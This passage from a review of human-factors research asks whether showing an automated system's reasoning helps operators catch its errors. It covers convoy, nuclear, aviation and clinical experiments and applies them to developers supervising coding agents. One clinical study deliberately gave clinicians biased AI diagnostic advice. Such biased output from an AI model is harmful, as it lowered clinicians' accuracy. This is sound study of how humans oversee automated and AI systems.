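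*Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) tested whether reminders help people use the information when they trust the program too much or too little. Whenever participants' trust was inappropriate, they were told to take their time and check the display carefully. These reminders did not improve accuracy or make the charts more useful. High transparency improved accuracy with or without the reminders.

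Another idea is to let operators ask for the rationale when they want it, since they might read it more carefully if they chose to see it. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, using two experiments with a Recommender that was right 80% of the time.

In the first, 73 students completed 50 missions with each fixed display and 50 on which they could choose the display. They chose high transparency on 39% of the missions where they had a choice, even though it took no longer to appear. Twelve students never chose it and four always did. They chose it more often for missions they had rated as difficult, but not for missions on which a mistake would cost them more of their bonus.

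Being able to choose did not improve accuracy. When students had no choice, the high-transparency display did not raise sensitivity. It raised the hit rate from 88% to 92% but also made students more inclined to accept advice, and the correct rejection rate did not change significantly.

The researchers wondered whether the first experiment's design had hidden the benefit. Students had seen part of each mission before the advice appeared, and the two fixed displays had alternated unpredictably, which could have stopped them from developing a routine for reading the charts. The second experiment, with 88 students, removed both features. Students chose high transparency on 43% of missions, which brought the average for the two experiments to 41%. As in the first experiment, having the choice did not improve accuracy.

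The fixed high-transparency display led to more hits and faster decisions, but its effect on sensitivity narrowly missed statistical significance. In the last of the three blocks, students with the charts had higher sensitivity than those with the simpler display, which suggests that people need practice before the charts help them.

It is surprising, on the cost-benefit account of checking, that the bonus had no effect. In an earlier experiment with the same kind of bonus, people checked more and rejected more wrong advice when the stakes were higher. The students may have thought the difference in bonus was too small to matter, although the researchers consider this unlikely.

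### Reviews and pooled results

To check whether the two weak results were unusual, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues combined them with four earlier experiments from their group. On average, high transparency increased the hit rate and sensitivity, sped up correct decisions, reduced workload and raised trust. It also made people more inclined to agree with the Recommender but did not improve the correct rejection rate. This is the clearest evidence of where the benefit comes from, because the six experiments used nearly the same task and measured both hits and correct rejections.

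However, all four earlier experiments in the pooled analysis found higher sensitivity, so the analysis evidently leaves out the 2021 experiment by Bhaskara, Duong and colleagues, which found lower sensitivity. Loft, who co-authored the pooled analysis, also worked on that experiment.

Reviews that cover more kinds of task reach more optimistic conclusions but contain less information about errors. Van de Merwe and colleagues searched for experiments published from 2000 to the start of 2021 and grouped the 17 they included by the participants' task.

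| Participant's task | Experiments | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Respond to proposals | 6 | Mostly better decisions, no change in workload, mixed effects on speed |
| Supervise and step in when needed | 5 | Often better performance and awareness, with exceptions |
| Monitor only | 6 | No clear pattern |

For the first group, the reviewers conclude that people in three experiments got better at both accepting correct proposals and rejecting wrong ones. But in the reviewers' detailed account, only one of the three experiments reports the two rates separately. The reviewers describe the other two as finding more correct responses or better decision accuracy, which people can achieve by accepting more good advice without rejecting more bad advice.

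The tasks in the second group are more like stopping an agent while it works. Operators of unmanned aircraft who could see each aircraft's past and planned route had better situation awareness and lower workload, and they began evasive manoeuvres sooner. But people who guided a robot around a track gained nothing when its messages also explained the purpose of each turn. They reported more workload, which the researchers attributed to the extra reading. Participants in the third group of experiments only watched, so these provide little evidence about whether transparency helps people intervene.

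The reviewers could not calculate an average effect because some papers reported almost no statistics. Sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176, and 12 of the 17 experiments used students or other people without relevant expertise. Every experiment made the display more transparent by adding information, so the results can't separate the benefit of a particular kind of information from the effect of showing more information.

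Pharmer and colleagues, who include Wickens, report that a meta-analysis by Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023) found a large average effect of transparency on the accuracy of people working with automation and a medium effect on their speed. These terms usually mean differences of about 0.8 and 0.5 standard deviations. In the 2024 vehicle experiment, the effect on sensitivity was only about 0.3 to 0.4.

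The meta-analysis also found that people relied more on automation when it was transparent, so the large effect on accuracy doesn't show that they caught more errors. Its definition of transparency also included confidence ratings, raw data and instructions about how a program works, so the average doesn't measure the effect of a written rationale.

### Applying these results to long text

The charts in the vehicle task were about as easy to use as a rationale can be. They always had the same layout and covered only three measures. Participants were trained to read them, then practised on dozens of missions and learned the right answer after each one. A developer who reads a reasoning trace has to find the relevant passages in text that is different every time, and may never learn whether the decision was right. The savings in time and effort from the charts are therefore weak evidence that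 traces would bring similar savings.

Format made a difference even within these experiments. In the 2025 comparison by Gegoff and colleagues, students who saw only the final scores took 19.9 seconds per correct decision, while those who also saw the calculations took 15.7. The researchers attribute the faster decisions to the fuller display's simple symbols. They suspect that the written explanations and complex graphics in some other experiments gave people more to process.

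The results for wrong advice are more relevant. Anyone who compared the charts with the map could see every mistake that led to a wrong recommendation. Participants still accepted more than a quarter of the wrong recommendations, about as many as without the charts, so making an error visible was not enough to make people notice it or act on it. A reasoning trace may not contain the error, so there is little reason to expect that adding a trace alone will raise the rate of correct rejections.

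A trace could still help more than the charts did. In the vehicle task, the map already showed everything participants needed to find a mistake, and they could work out the right answer alone in about 14 seconds. A developer may need an hour to check whether order numbers are unique. A trace that includes that assumption and the function behind it could save far more work than a bar chart, just as the highlighted route helped most in the largest mazes.

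To test such a trace, a company would need to plant errors and count how many of them developers catch. In the vehicle experiments, speed, trust and overall accuracy improved while the number of errors caught stayed the same.

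## When does added reasoning information make operators do worse?

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment for the US Army in which a short written reason cut the number of wrong recommendations that people accepted by about two thirds. Adding one more number to the message undid most of that gain. In a second experiment in the same paper, reasons made almost no difference.

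### The first convoy experiment

Participants supervised a convoy of three vehicles in a simulated city: their own crewed vehicle, an unmanned aircraft and an unmanned ground vehicle. Whenever the convoy approached a possible hazard, a program called RoboLeader recommended a detour. Participants either accepted it or kept to the original route. They had no information about the detour except the researchers' assurance that it was at least as safe.

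An icon on the map marked each hazard, such as dense fog or a possible roadside bomb. In a text window just below RoboLeader's, a commander reported whether the hazard was real or had cleared. On each mission, two of RoboLeader's six recommendations were wrong because the original route was safe. Participants could always work out the right answer from the map and the commander's messages.

Participants also had to click on armed enemies in the vehicles' camera feeds, ignore messages meant for other units, and answer 18 questions per mission about the situation. A message arrived about every 30 seconds. The route decision itself was less hurried, because the simulation paused once a participant acknowledged a recommendation.

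The researchers divided 60 people into three groups of 20. The first group saw only the recommendation. The second also saw a reason, such as a potential roadside bomb. The third saw the recommendation, the reason and the age of the information behind it, for example "TOR: 1", which meant that RoboLeader had received the report an hour earlier. The researchers added this timestamp to encourage people to think about the quality of the information. They told participants what the number meant but not how to use it.

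Most participants were students at the University of Central Florida, with an average age of 21. They trained for about an hour and a half, had to score 90% on a test, and then completed three half-hour missions. Each person therefore judged 12 right recommendations and six wrong ones. (Three other recruits fell asleep during their sessions, and the researchers excluded them.)

| Average per person | Recommendation only | With reason | With reason and timestamp |
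|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations accepted (of 6) | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| Right recommendations rejected (of 12) | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| Correct rejection rate | 46% | 81% | 56% |
| Hit rate | 93% | 91% | 94% |
| Correct decisions (of 18) | 14.10 | 15.70 | 14.70 |
| Decision time | 7.6 seconds | 7.5 seconds | 8.1 seconds |
| Workload (out of 100) | 64.7 | 65.2 | 60.7 |
| Trust (12 to 84) | 58.6 | 54.4 | 61.6 |
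| Usability (8 to 56) | 46.8 | 40.8 | 45.8 |

The reasons helped people catch errors. The group that saw them accepted significantly fewer wrong recommendations than either of the other groups, and did not reject significantly more right ones.

The map already showed the hazard, so the reason gave participants no new information. But it put the hazard's name beside the recommendation, directly above the commander's messages, which probably helped participants remember whether the commander had mentioned that hazard. The charts in the vehicle task, by contrast, repeated the program's mistakes.

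The evidence that the timestamp did harm is weaker. The timestamp group accepted 1.5 more wrong recommendations per person than the group with reasons alone, but with groups this small, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 2.7. *The Effect of Agent Reasoning Transparency on Automation Bias* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2016), an earlier paper on the same experiment, also reports that performance fell when the timestamp was added, but the drop from 15.70 to 14.70 correct decisions was not statistically significant. For comparison, someone who accepted every recommendation unread would have made 12 correct decisions.

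The group that performed best gave RoboLeader the lowest ratings. Its trust scores were significantly lower than those of the timestamp group, and its usability scores were significantly lower than those of both other groups. This fits the Army researchers' view that trust should match reliability. But a company that chose among the three displays based on user ratings would have rejected the one that led to the best performance.

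Sensitivity (d′) and bias (c) both changed. Calculated roughly from the group averages, d′ was 1.4 with the recommendation alone, 2.2 with the reason and 1.7 with the timestamp, and c was −0.8, −0.2 and −0.7 respectively. Two recommendations were right for every wrong one, so if both kinds of error were equally serious, the best values of c would have been about −0.5, −0.3 and −0.4. People who saw only the reason were therefore about as ready to accept recommendations as they should have been, while the other two groups accepted them too readily.

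### Why reasons made little difference in the second experiment

In the second experiment, with 60 new participants, the map also showed hazards on the detour. There were two on the detour and one on the original route, and RoboLeader's reasons covered all three. A typical message listed a potential roadside bomb (H), a potential sniper (M) and dense fog (L). The letters showed whether RoboLeader had given each hazard high, medium or low weight. For the timestamp group, the message also gave each hazard's age, making nine pieces of information in total.

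| Average per person | Recommendation only | With reasons | With reasons and timestamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations accepted (of 6) | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.50 |
| Right recommendations rejected (of 12) | 3.75 | 3.80 | 3.10 |
| Correct rejection rate | 83% | 85% | 75% |
| Hit rate | 69% | 68% | 74% |
| Correct decisions (of 18) | 13.20 | 13.30 | 13.40 |
| Decision time | 10.9 seconds | 12.5 seconds | 12.5 seconds |
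| Enemies detected | 45.3 | 47.7 | 40.3 |
| Workload (out of 100) | 67.0 | 62.8 | 61.5 |

The three groups accepted and rejected recommendations at similar rates, and none of those differences was significant. Trust and usability ratings were also similar.

Knowing more about the detour mainly made these participants more reluctant to accept recommendations. Even without reasons, they accepted only one wrong recommendation in six, compared with more than half in the first experiment, but they also rejected 31% of the right ones, up from 7%. Their d′, which measures how well they told right recommendations from wrong ones, was about 1.5, hardly higher than the 1.4 in the first experiment, while c, which measures reluctance to accept, moved from −0.8 to +0.2.

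Wright and colleagues suggest that the map caused this reluctance. With two hazards on the detour and only one on the original route, participants had more reasons to reject the detour. They therefore warn against drawing strong conclusions from the low number of wrong acceptances. They also warn against comparing the two experiments too closely, because both the map and RoboLeader's messages had changed.

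This reluctance partly explains why the reasons made so little difference, since wrong acceptances could hardly fall any further. But participants also rejected nearly four of the 12 correct recommendations, and the reasons didn't reduce that number either. The format of the reasons may explain this. In the first experiment, participants could compare one named hazard with the commander's messages. In the second, the letters showed how RoboLeader had weighed three hazards, but participants may have had no easy way to tell whether the weights were sensible.

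### Overload, ambiguity or complacency?

In the first experiment, people accepted more wrong recommendations when they saw the timestamp. They may have been overloaded with information. They may have found the number ambiguous, because they could read it easily but didn't know what it implied for the decision. Or they may have become complacent and stopped checking the recommendations. Wright and colleagues use all three explanations at different points, but the explanations can call for different fixes. A shorter message would help with overload, while an ambiguous message may need to be longer.

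Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that the timestamp would lead to more wrong acceptances because too much information would overload people. Wrong acceptances did increase, but the researchers found little sign of overload. The timestamp group reported the lowest workload of the three groups, although the difference was not significant. Its members also reported less time pressure and frustration than those who saw only the reason, but neither difference met the researchers' strict threshold for these separate ratings. Their pupils were no wider than those of the other groups, and they detected as many enemies.

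Wright, Chen and colleagues (2016) conclude in *Agent Reasoning Transparency's Effect on Operator Workload* that the added information increased effort. However, the average effort rating rose only from 71.3 with the reason to 72.3 with the timestamp, and it was highest, at 76.3, among people who saw no reason.

The timestamp was also very short, and participants could take their time because the simulation had paused. If participants had been overloaded, those with better working memory should have coped better. In the first experiment, scores on a reading and memory test did not predict who caught wrong recommendations. In the second, people with better working memory accepted fewer wrong recommendations overall, but this advantage did not differ significantly between displays.

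Complacency fits some of the results better. People with the timestamp trusted RoboLeader more than those who saw only the reason, and scored higher on questions about what was around the convoy. The researchers consider it likely that they gave more attention to their surroundings because they were giving less to the route. A test of situation awareness could therefore have favoured the timestamp display even though its users accepted more than twice as many wrong recommendations.

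Decision times are some evidence against complacency. People who accept recommendations without thinking should do so quickly, but the timestamp group took about eight seconds to accept a wrong recommendation, roughly as long as they took to correctly reject one. The group shown only reasons accepted the fewest wrong recommendations, but accepted them fastest, in about six seconds. Either speed is a poor guide to complacency here, or this group was the most complacent when it did make mistakes.

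*The Effect of Agent Reasoning Transparency on Complacent Behavior* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) also analysed where on the screen participants had looked, to help explain why they accepted wrong recommendations. It concludes that people who saw none of the agent's reasons were probably complacent, while those who saw the timestamp were more likely overwhelmed by the amount or type of information. This is useful evidence that the two groups made the same mistake for different reasons. It doesn't settle whether the amount or the type of information was to blame, though the timestamp was only a single number.

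The timestamp's ambiguity best explains why results varied so much within the group that saw it. Six of the 20 people in that group caught all six wrong recommendations, while two accepted all six, which nobody did in the group that saw only the reason. The timestamp evidently didn't confuse everyone, since six of the 12 people in the experiment who made no mistakes were in the timestamp group. One participant might have taken "4 hours" as a warning that the report was out of date and checked the commander's messages, while another took "1 hour" as a sign that the report was reliable. Wright and colleagues acknowledge that people may have used the number differently, since nobody had told them how to use it.

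Ambiguity could also lead to complacency. Participants who couldn't tell what the age implied might have assumed that RoboLeader had already taken it into account, and accepted the recommendation. This would explain their higher trust and lower time pressure even if they hadn't ignored the message.

The timestamp showed very little of how RoboLeader worked. Participants could not tell from it whether the program gave old reports less weight or considered their age at all. In her dissertation on the two experiments, *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior* (2016), Wright calls the fullest reasoning "so transparent as to become ambiguous", but a longer message explaining whether and how RoboLeader used the reports' age might have been clearer.

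In the convoy experiments, the ambiguous timestamp seems to have made people more willing to accept recommendations. In both experiments, people who saw it accepted more right recommendations and more wrong ones than people who saw reasons alone, although only the increase in wrong acceptances in the first experiment was significant. The timestamp may have reassured them because it suggested that RoboLeader kept careful records. A remark that openly expresses doubt, such as "this may not cover refunds", could still make people more cautious.

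This push towards acceptance was harmful in the first experiment because people then accepted recommendations too readily. In the second, people were rejecting too many good recommendations, so the same push did not reduce the number of correct decisions. So whether a detail hurts overall may depend partly on how willing people were to accept advice before they saw the detail.

### How far the results apply

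The researchers calculated that with groups of 20 they could reliably detect only medium-to-large effects. Each participant saw only six wrong recommendations, so a single decision changed that person's correct rejection rate by 17 percentage points. The harm from the timestamp was statistically significant in only one of the two experiments, in a comparison of 40 people.

The participants in these experiments were also new to the task. An experienced convoy commander would probably know how much weight to give a four-hour-old report of a roadside bomb, and how quickly fog clears. Details that were ambiguous to students might have been useful to a commander, so the experiments may overstate the harm to experts and understate how much such details would help them.

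The experiments show even less about long explanations. In the first, the researchers added a single number to a reason a few words long. They did not test a longer argument, an equally short but irrelevant detail, or a timestamp with a rule for using it, any of which would have helped separate the effect of length from the effect of ambiguity. The second experiment had longer messages, but the researchers also changed the map. Neither experiment can show that people do worse simply because they see more of a program's reasoning, and neither resembles reading a language model's trace of several thousand words.

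### What makes added information harmful

The convoy experiments suggest that added information is likely to make operators do worse under four conditions. According to the effort-of-checking account, each one either makes checking more work or makes a check less likely to find the error.

The best-supported cause is ambiguity about how the information should affect the decision. A coding agent might report "All tests passed, 14:10" but have last edited the payment code at 14:25. A developer who can see both times can tell that the tests did not cover the final version. If only the test time is shown, the developer may take it as a sign that the agent tested its work recently.

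Information can also be clear but irrelevant to the decision. In the experiment where people guided a robot around a track, messages explaining the purpose of each turn increased workload without improving performance. RoboLeader's timestamp was arguably irrelevant too, since the commander's messages already showed whether the route was safe. For the double-charge fix, a paragraph on why the agent chose a variable name would take time to read without helping the developer judge whether customers could still be charged twice.

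Extra reading does more harm when operators have competing tasks, and the harm may appear in a different task from the one the display is meant to support. In the second convoy experiment, people who saw timestamps detected about seven fewer enemies than those who saw only the reasons, a difference just short of statistical significance. Their route decisions were no worse, so a researcher who measured only those would have missed the possible harm. Similarly, a developer who spends longer on one agent's reasoning might review that change just as well but have less time for the next. The evidence that competing tasks increase the harm is indirect, because all groups had the same extra tasks.

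Lastly, added reasoning can make operators do worse when they have to combine information from separate displays. Participants in the convoy study had to match a hazard in RoboLeader's window with an icon on the map and a message from the commander that might have arrived earlier. The short reason, with one hazard, seems to have made this easier, but three hazards, each with a weight and an age, gave participants far more to match. Wright and colleagues did not vary the layout, so it is unclear how much the separate displays contributed. A developer has a similar job when the reasoning appears in one panel and the diff in another.

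Designers can sometimes remove several of these problems at once by having the system make the comparison for the operator. RoboLeader could have displayed "The commander has since reported this route clear" instead of a timestamp. Instead of the time of the last test run, a coding tool could show "Payment code edited since the last test run" beside the edited lines.

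## Do the findings hold for licensed and experienced operators?

Most of the people in the experiments were students. Of the 17 experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, 12 used people who were not experts in the task, and one paper did not say who took part. Of the other four, one used licensed nuclear operators, one used airline pilots, and two used ordinary car drivers. The drivers only watched a self-driving car and never had to take over, so those two experiments provide little evidence about stepping in at the right moment. That leaves two papers about professionals, plus a few studies published after the review's search ended in January 2021.

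Researchers often test students because professionals are hard to recruit. *Novices as models of expert operators* describes how the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) worked with the University of Central Florida to test students on common control-room tasks, since the NRC could not get enough trained operators for adequate statistics. The NRC did not assume that students would behave like operators, and after a workshop in March 2018 it set out to check its first findings with formerly licensed operators. That work concerned workload and performance in different control rooms, not displayed reasoning, but the same doubt about whether findings hold for experienced operators applies to the vehicle and convoy experiments.

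### Three experiments in a nuclear control room

The fullest evidence about professionals comes from three experiments with licensed operating crews, reported in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019). The crews worked in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole nuclear power plant.

The first two experiments were about automation that controls individual parts of the plant. For example, interlocks block actions that would be dangerous at the time, controllers keep temperatures or pressures where they should be, and automatic programs switch groups of components on or off in a fixed order. With ordinary displays, operators have to infer much of this activity from the plant's readings. The transparent displays showed it beside the relevant component, added detailed screens for controllers and programs, and announced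 some of it aloud.

Crews using the transparent displays responded faster to minor and major upsets. They detected more deviations, such as alarms, were more successful at completing sequences such as a start-up, and rated the work as less complex.

Situation awareness improved only in the second experiment, and only when the spoken messages included the reason for an equipment failure as well as which equipment had failed. Van de Merwe and colleagues caution that the questionnaire behind this result may measure people's confidence in their awareness more than the awareness itself.

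*Human-centered automation experimental studies of two human-machine interface designs* (Britt, Skjerve and colleagues, 2002) appears to describe the same two experiments as the 2019 paper. Licensed operators dealt with two kinds of automation malfunction, with or without explicit information about what the automation was doing. In the first experiment, this information had no clear effect on how well the operators and the automation performed together, but the researchers learned what to change in the display. The second experiment found a clear effect. If these are the same experiments, the first was less successful than the 2019 paper implies, and the designers needed to see professionals use the display before they could make it effective.

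In the third experiment, an automated agent ran the whole plant by carrying out the operating procedures. It started the reactor from cold while the crew monitored it and stepped in when something interrupted it. Two extra screens showed which part of the sequence the agent was working on, any alerts, its past actions, and the actions still to come. Crews without these screens had to work out the state of the plant from the plant's readings.

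| | Experiments 1 and 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | Devices that control single components | An agent that runs the whole plant |
| Added information | Current activity, with a diagnosis in some spoken messages | Current step, alerts, planned actions, history |
| Where it appeared | Beside the components, on extra screens and in speech | On two separate screens |
| Response to upsets | Faster | No clear benefit |
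| Deviations detected | More | Fewer |
| Workload | Lower | No change |
| Situation awareness | No change in the first, better in the second | No change |

Crews with the extra screens also checked system information less often. Skraaning and Jamieson conclude that transparency helps with component-level automation, but that designers should be cautious about assuming it will help with agents.

### Why the results differed

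Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the crews in the third experiment did not have enough attention for both the plant and the agent, and that the separate screens drew their attention. Time spent looking at the agent would explain why the crews noticed fewer problems in the plant. A developer could make the same mistake by following an agent's reasoning closely and skimming the diff.

The separate screens can't be the whole explanation, because the first two experiments also had some dedicated screens. The screens' content may matter more. The agent's plan and history mostly described the agent, such as which step it had reached, while a spoken diagnosis gave the crew the cause of a problem in the plant, such as a stuck valve.

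The operators also had little experience with this kind of automation. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) describe a 2009 simulator experiment that closely matches the third one, and note that its operators "were unfamiliar with automation that took active control of the whole plant". By contrast, a licensed operator would normally know the kinds of interlocks and controllers used in the first two experiments.

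The 2009 experiment also varied other factors, including the overview displays, the difficulty of the scenarios, and whether operators were responsible for more than one reactor unit, so it is hard to attribute the poor result to any single cause. The result is still a warning for coding agents, which also carry out long sequences of actions and show their plans and histories. But a developer reviewing a finished change can stop and read, whereas a nuclear crew has to keep watching a running plant.

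### Do professionals lose track of the plant?

Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that professionals suffer as much from automation as laboratory research predicts. In the meta-analysis of 18 experiments, more automation went with better routine performance but worse recovery after a breakdown. The plant-wide agent should therefore have left crews badly prepared to step in. The researchers searched the 2009 data for cases of this, using performance scores, video, simulator logs and interviews. They found 17 probable cases, and 127 in which the crew had kept up with events. After process experts examined the 17 cases, the researchers concluded that the expected loss of performance had not occurred.

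Two experiments on automated operating procedures did not show the expected trade-off either. In one, at a French simulator, automated procedures made routine work more efficient, but more automation did not affect people's handling of failures, situation awareness or workload. Jamieson and Skraaning compared these experiments with four others in realistic settings. In one of the four, with air traffic controllers, the degree of automation was not related to any of the six measures in the comparison.

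These findings don't prove that professionals are immune. The French experiment had very few participants, most of them engineers rather than licensed operators, and small experiments often miss real effects. But the operators' training may protect them. Bye (2020), in *Operating Crew Performance with Advanced Technologies*, argues from three studies that new technology affects performance through the control room's working practices. In one case, people without a licence missed errors in computerized procedures, while a crew at a plant's training simulator checked everything, as its rules of conduct required. A display is less likely to make a crew complacent if the crew checks every step regardless of what it shows. This habit comes from the workplace, so skilled people elsewhere may not have it.

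### Pilots, controllers and navigators

The airline pilots in the 2022 review acted as ground staff who help aircraft land elsewhere when their destination is unavailable. A program recommended a diversion, and the pilots had to check that it was valid. They checked the recommendation less when the program showed more information about it.

The pilots may have checked less because the display already covered part of the check, for example by showing that the program had compared the runways, or because a detailed recommendation looked more trustworthy. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to count how many invalid diversions pilots accept with each display. The nuclear crews who made fewer checks in the third experiment also detected fewer deviations, which is some reason to worry about the pilots' reduced checking.

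In another experiment from the review, people acted as air traffic controllers and accepted or rejected a program's advice on keeping aircraft apart. More transparency led to fewer conflicts between aircraft. But the reviewers did not count these participants as experts, so the result can't show how working controllers would use the same display.

In a later experiment, *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) asked 34 ship navigators to interpret information from an autonomous system that steers ships away from collisions and shallow water. The experiment can show whether professionals understand what a system is doing and how much effort that takes, but it does not directly test whether they would overrule a dangerous manoeuvre.

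### Army aviators and an extra panel

In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) tested 24 US Army aviators who had flown an average of about 2,590 hours. The aviators did four jobs at once in a desktop simulation: putting out warning lights, answering radio calls, keeping a drifting circle on target with a joystick, and balancing the fuel in two tanks. An automated assistant could take over any of these jobs when it estimated that the aviator had too much to do. It was designed to perform about as well as a novice or slightly better.

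Each aviator completed four ten-minute sessions. In two of them, an extra panel showed the assistant's estimate of the aviator's workload and the thresholds at which it would act, and gave the aviator some influence over the assistant's decisions. In the other two, the aviator saw only a set of switches. The researchers also varied how control passed between the aviator and the assistant. Sometimes the assistant suggested a change and left the decision to the aviator, and sometimes it made the change itself.

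Vogl and colleagues conclude that the panel increased workload and reduced situation awareness. They recommend hiding it by default in demanding phases of flight and showing it on request. But their averages support only part of the conclusion. The table combines the two kinds of handoff.

| Measure | Switches only | With extra panel | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated workload (out of 100) | 61.4 | 61.0 | No |
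| Multitasking efficiency | 0.63 | 0.80 | Yes |
| Score for watching the warning lights | 65.2 | 67.5 | Yes |
| Comprehension of the situation (0 to 1) | 0.78 | 0.70 | Yes |
| Prediction of what comes next (0 to 1) | 0.29 | 0.63 | Yes |

According to these figures, aviators multitasked better with the panel, watched the lights slightly better and were far better at predicting what would happen next. In the text, the researchers report the opposite on all three. They reversed the signs of the performance scores so that higher numbers always meant more workload, which may have caused some of the confusion but wouldn't explain the prediction scores. Unless the printed averages are wrong, the experiment does not show that the panel overloaded the aviators.

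The paper's text and figures agree that comprehension fell when the panel was present. The fall was largest when the assistant took control without asking, with the average score dropping from 0.70 to 0.57. When aviators decided on the handoff themselves, it dropped only from 0.85 to 0.82. Who decided on the handoff affected comprehension more than the panel did, and aviators also handled radio calls much better when they made that decision.

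The experiment doesn't measure correct rejections, because the aviators were not judging recommendations that were right or wrong. Their experience may also have helped them less than their flight hours suggest, because flying a helicopter is quite different from doing four small tasks on a desktop computer, and none of the aviators had used the assistant before.

### Clinicians and faulty advice

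Medicine allows a more direct test, because researchers can give clinicians deliberately wrong advice. Jabbour and colleagues did this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), a randomized study of 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States. Participants judged the likely causes of patients' acute respiratory failure from written descriptions and chest X-rays.

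Some of the AI predictions came from a reasonably accurate model, while others were systematically biased. One biased version leaned towards pneumonia whenever the patient was at least 80 years old. Some participants also saw an explanation, a heat map of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the prediction. For the biased predictions, the highlighted areas had no bearing on the diagnosis, so an attentive clinician could have noticed that something was wrong.

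| AI advice | Change in accuracy without explanation | Change with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are relative to the clinicians' 73% accuracy without AI. Biased advice lowered accuracy by 11 points, and adding heat maps reduced that loss by only about two points, a difference that was not statistically significant. The bad advice misled participants despite their clinical training, and seeing a flawed explanation did little to warn them.

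This result resembles the one from the vehicle task, in which students could see the program's mistakes in its charts but rejected no more of its wrong advice. It is the best evidence here that the problem extends beyond students. However, a heat map is hard to use as a check. It shows which parts of the image influenced the model's output but not what it detected there, and a doctor has to know what a sensible map would look like. Clinicians might catch more errors with written claims, such as "there is fluid at the base of the left lung", which they could confirm or refute.

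### Can explanations become a burden for experts?

Research on teaching gives reason to expect that experts and novices will respond differently to the same explanation. *The Expertise Reversal Effect* (Kalyuga, Ayres and colleagues, 2003) reviews evidence that guidance which helps beginners can become useless or harmful once they know more. In one line of experiments with electrical circuit diagrams, beginners learned more when the diagrams included written explanations, but more experienced trainees did better with the diagram alone.

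The usual explanation is that working memory can hold only a few new items at a time. A beginner doesn't yet understand the circuit, so the text supplies connections that they would otherwise have to work out. Someone with more experience recognises the circuit as a familiar pattern. If the text is hard to ignore, they have to read it and match it to what they already know, which takes effort and teaches them nothing.

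The same could happen with a coding agent. A new developer may need an explanation of why two simultaneous requests can charge a customer twice, but an experienced one will recognise the problem from the diff, and reading three paragraphs about it would only delay the review.

However, participants in the classic experiments studied correct material and were then tested on what they had learned. An operator who supervises automation has to check whether the explanation is right. An expert who learns little from an explanation might therefore still find it quite useful for detecting the agent's mistakes. For example, the paragraph on simultaneous requests could reveal that the agent has misunderstood how the shop's database works, but only to someone who knows the database.

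A study of doctors comes closer to supervision. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023), Gaube and colleagues gave radiologists and other physicians correct diagnostic advice, with or without marks on the image to show what the advice was based on. The marks considerably helped the physicians who weren't radiologists. Radiologists benefited less, as the theory would predict, but a reversal would require them to do worse with the marks than without them. Because all the advice was correct, the study can't show which group would have been better at catching errors.

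A full test of supervision would give novices and experts the same advice, some of it wrong, with and without the reasons. None of the nuclear, aviation or navigation experiments was designed this way. Comparing novices in one experiment with experts in another can't isolate the effect of expertise, because the displays differ too. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency in the Operation of Nuclear Plants*, found that even displays based on the three-level transparency model put different information at each level, including those designed by the laboratory that proposed the model.

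### Knowing the task and knowing the automation

"Expert" can mean knowing the task or knowing the system being supervised. *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) lists unfamiliarity with the automation and a wrong understanding of how it works as separate causes of trouble, and notes that some designs are so complex that people struggle with them even after extensive training. An operator who is excellent at the job can still have any of these problems.

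The crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, are an extreme example. The aircraft had an automatic function called MCAS that could push the nose down. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe report that its developers designed it to work unnoticed, and Boeing left it out of the pilots' manuals. When a faulty sensor gave it wrong data, MCAS behaved as designed and repeatedly pushed the nose down. The pilots were trained to fly the aircraft, but the crew in the first crash had never been told about MCAS. They lacked the first level of transparency, which is basic information about what the automation is doing, and would have needed it before detailed reasons could help.

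The experiments also combine the two kinds of knowledge in different ways.

| Participants | Did they know the task? | Did they know the automation? | Effect of showing more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students choosing vehicles | After training | Yes, after many missions with feedback | Accepted more right advice, rejected no more wrong advice |
| Nuclear crews with component automation | Yes | Probably | Responded faster and detected more deviations |
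| Nuclear crews with a plant-wide agent | Yes | No | Detected fewer deviations |
| Army aviators | They could fly, but the simulation was new | No | Mixed |
| Hospital clinicians | Yes | No | Little protection from biased advice |

Some of the students knew the automation better than the professionals did. The clinicians had only a handful of cases from which to judge the AI, and could not know that it was biased against particular patients.

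Knowing the task should help a person find an error once they look, which is q in the inequality for when a check is worthwhile. Knowing the automation should give them a better estimate of p, the chance that there is an error to find. A clinician with excellent judgement may look too briefly if they believe the model is almost always right, while someone who knows exactly how often a system fails may look hard and still miss the problem.

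The table is too small to separate the effects of the two, since the displays and tasks also varied. But the contrast between the nuclear experiments suggests that researchers should measure both. They could recruit equally qualified operators, give half of them several weeks with the automation, and then test everyone with the same displays and planted failures.

For developers, programming skill is knowledge of the task, and whether it helps them find defects is a separate question. They gain knowledge of the automation by working with a particular agent and finding out later which of its changes were faulty. That knowledge can go out of date when a provider replaces the model behind the agent. A developer who had learned that the agent handles databases reliably but often makes mistakes with dates may have to start again.

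## What do coding agents show of their reasoning, and how true is it?

A developer new to an agent has to learn where it tends to go wrong, and much of the evidence is what the agent displays. Most of this is text that a language model wrote about its own work, and the developer usually sees only part of it.

### What the agents display

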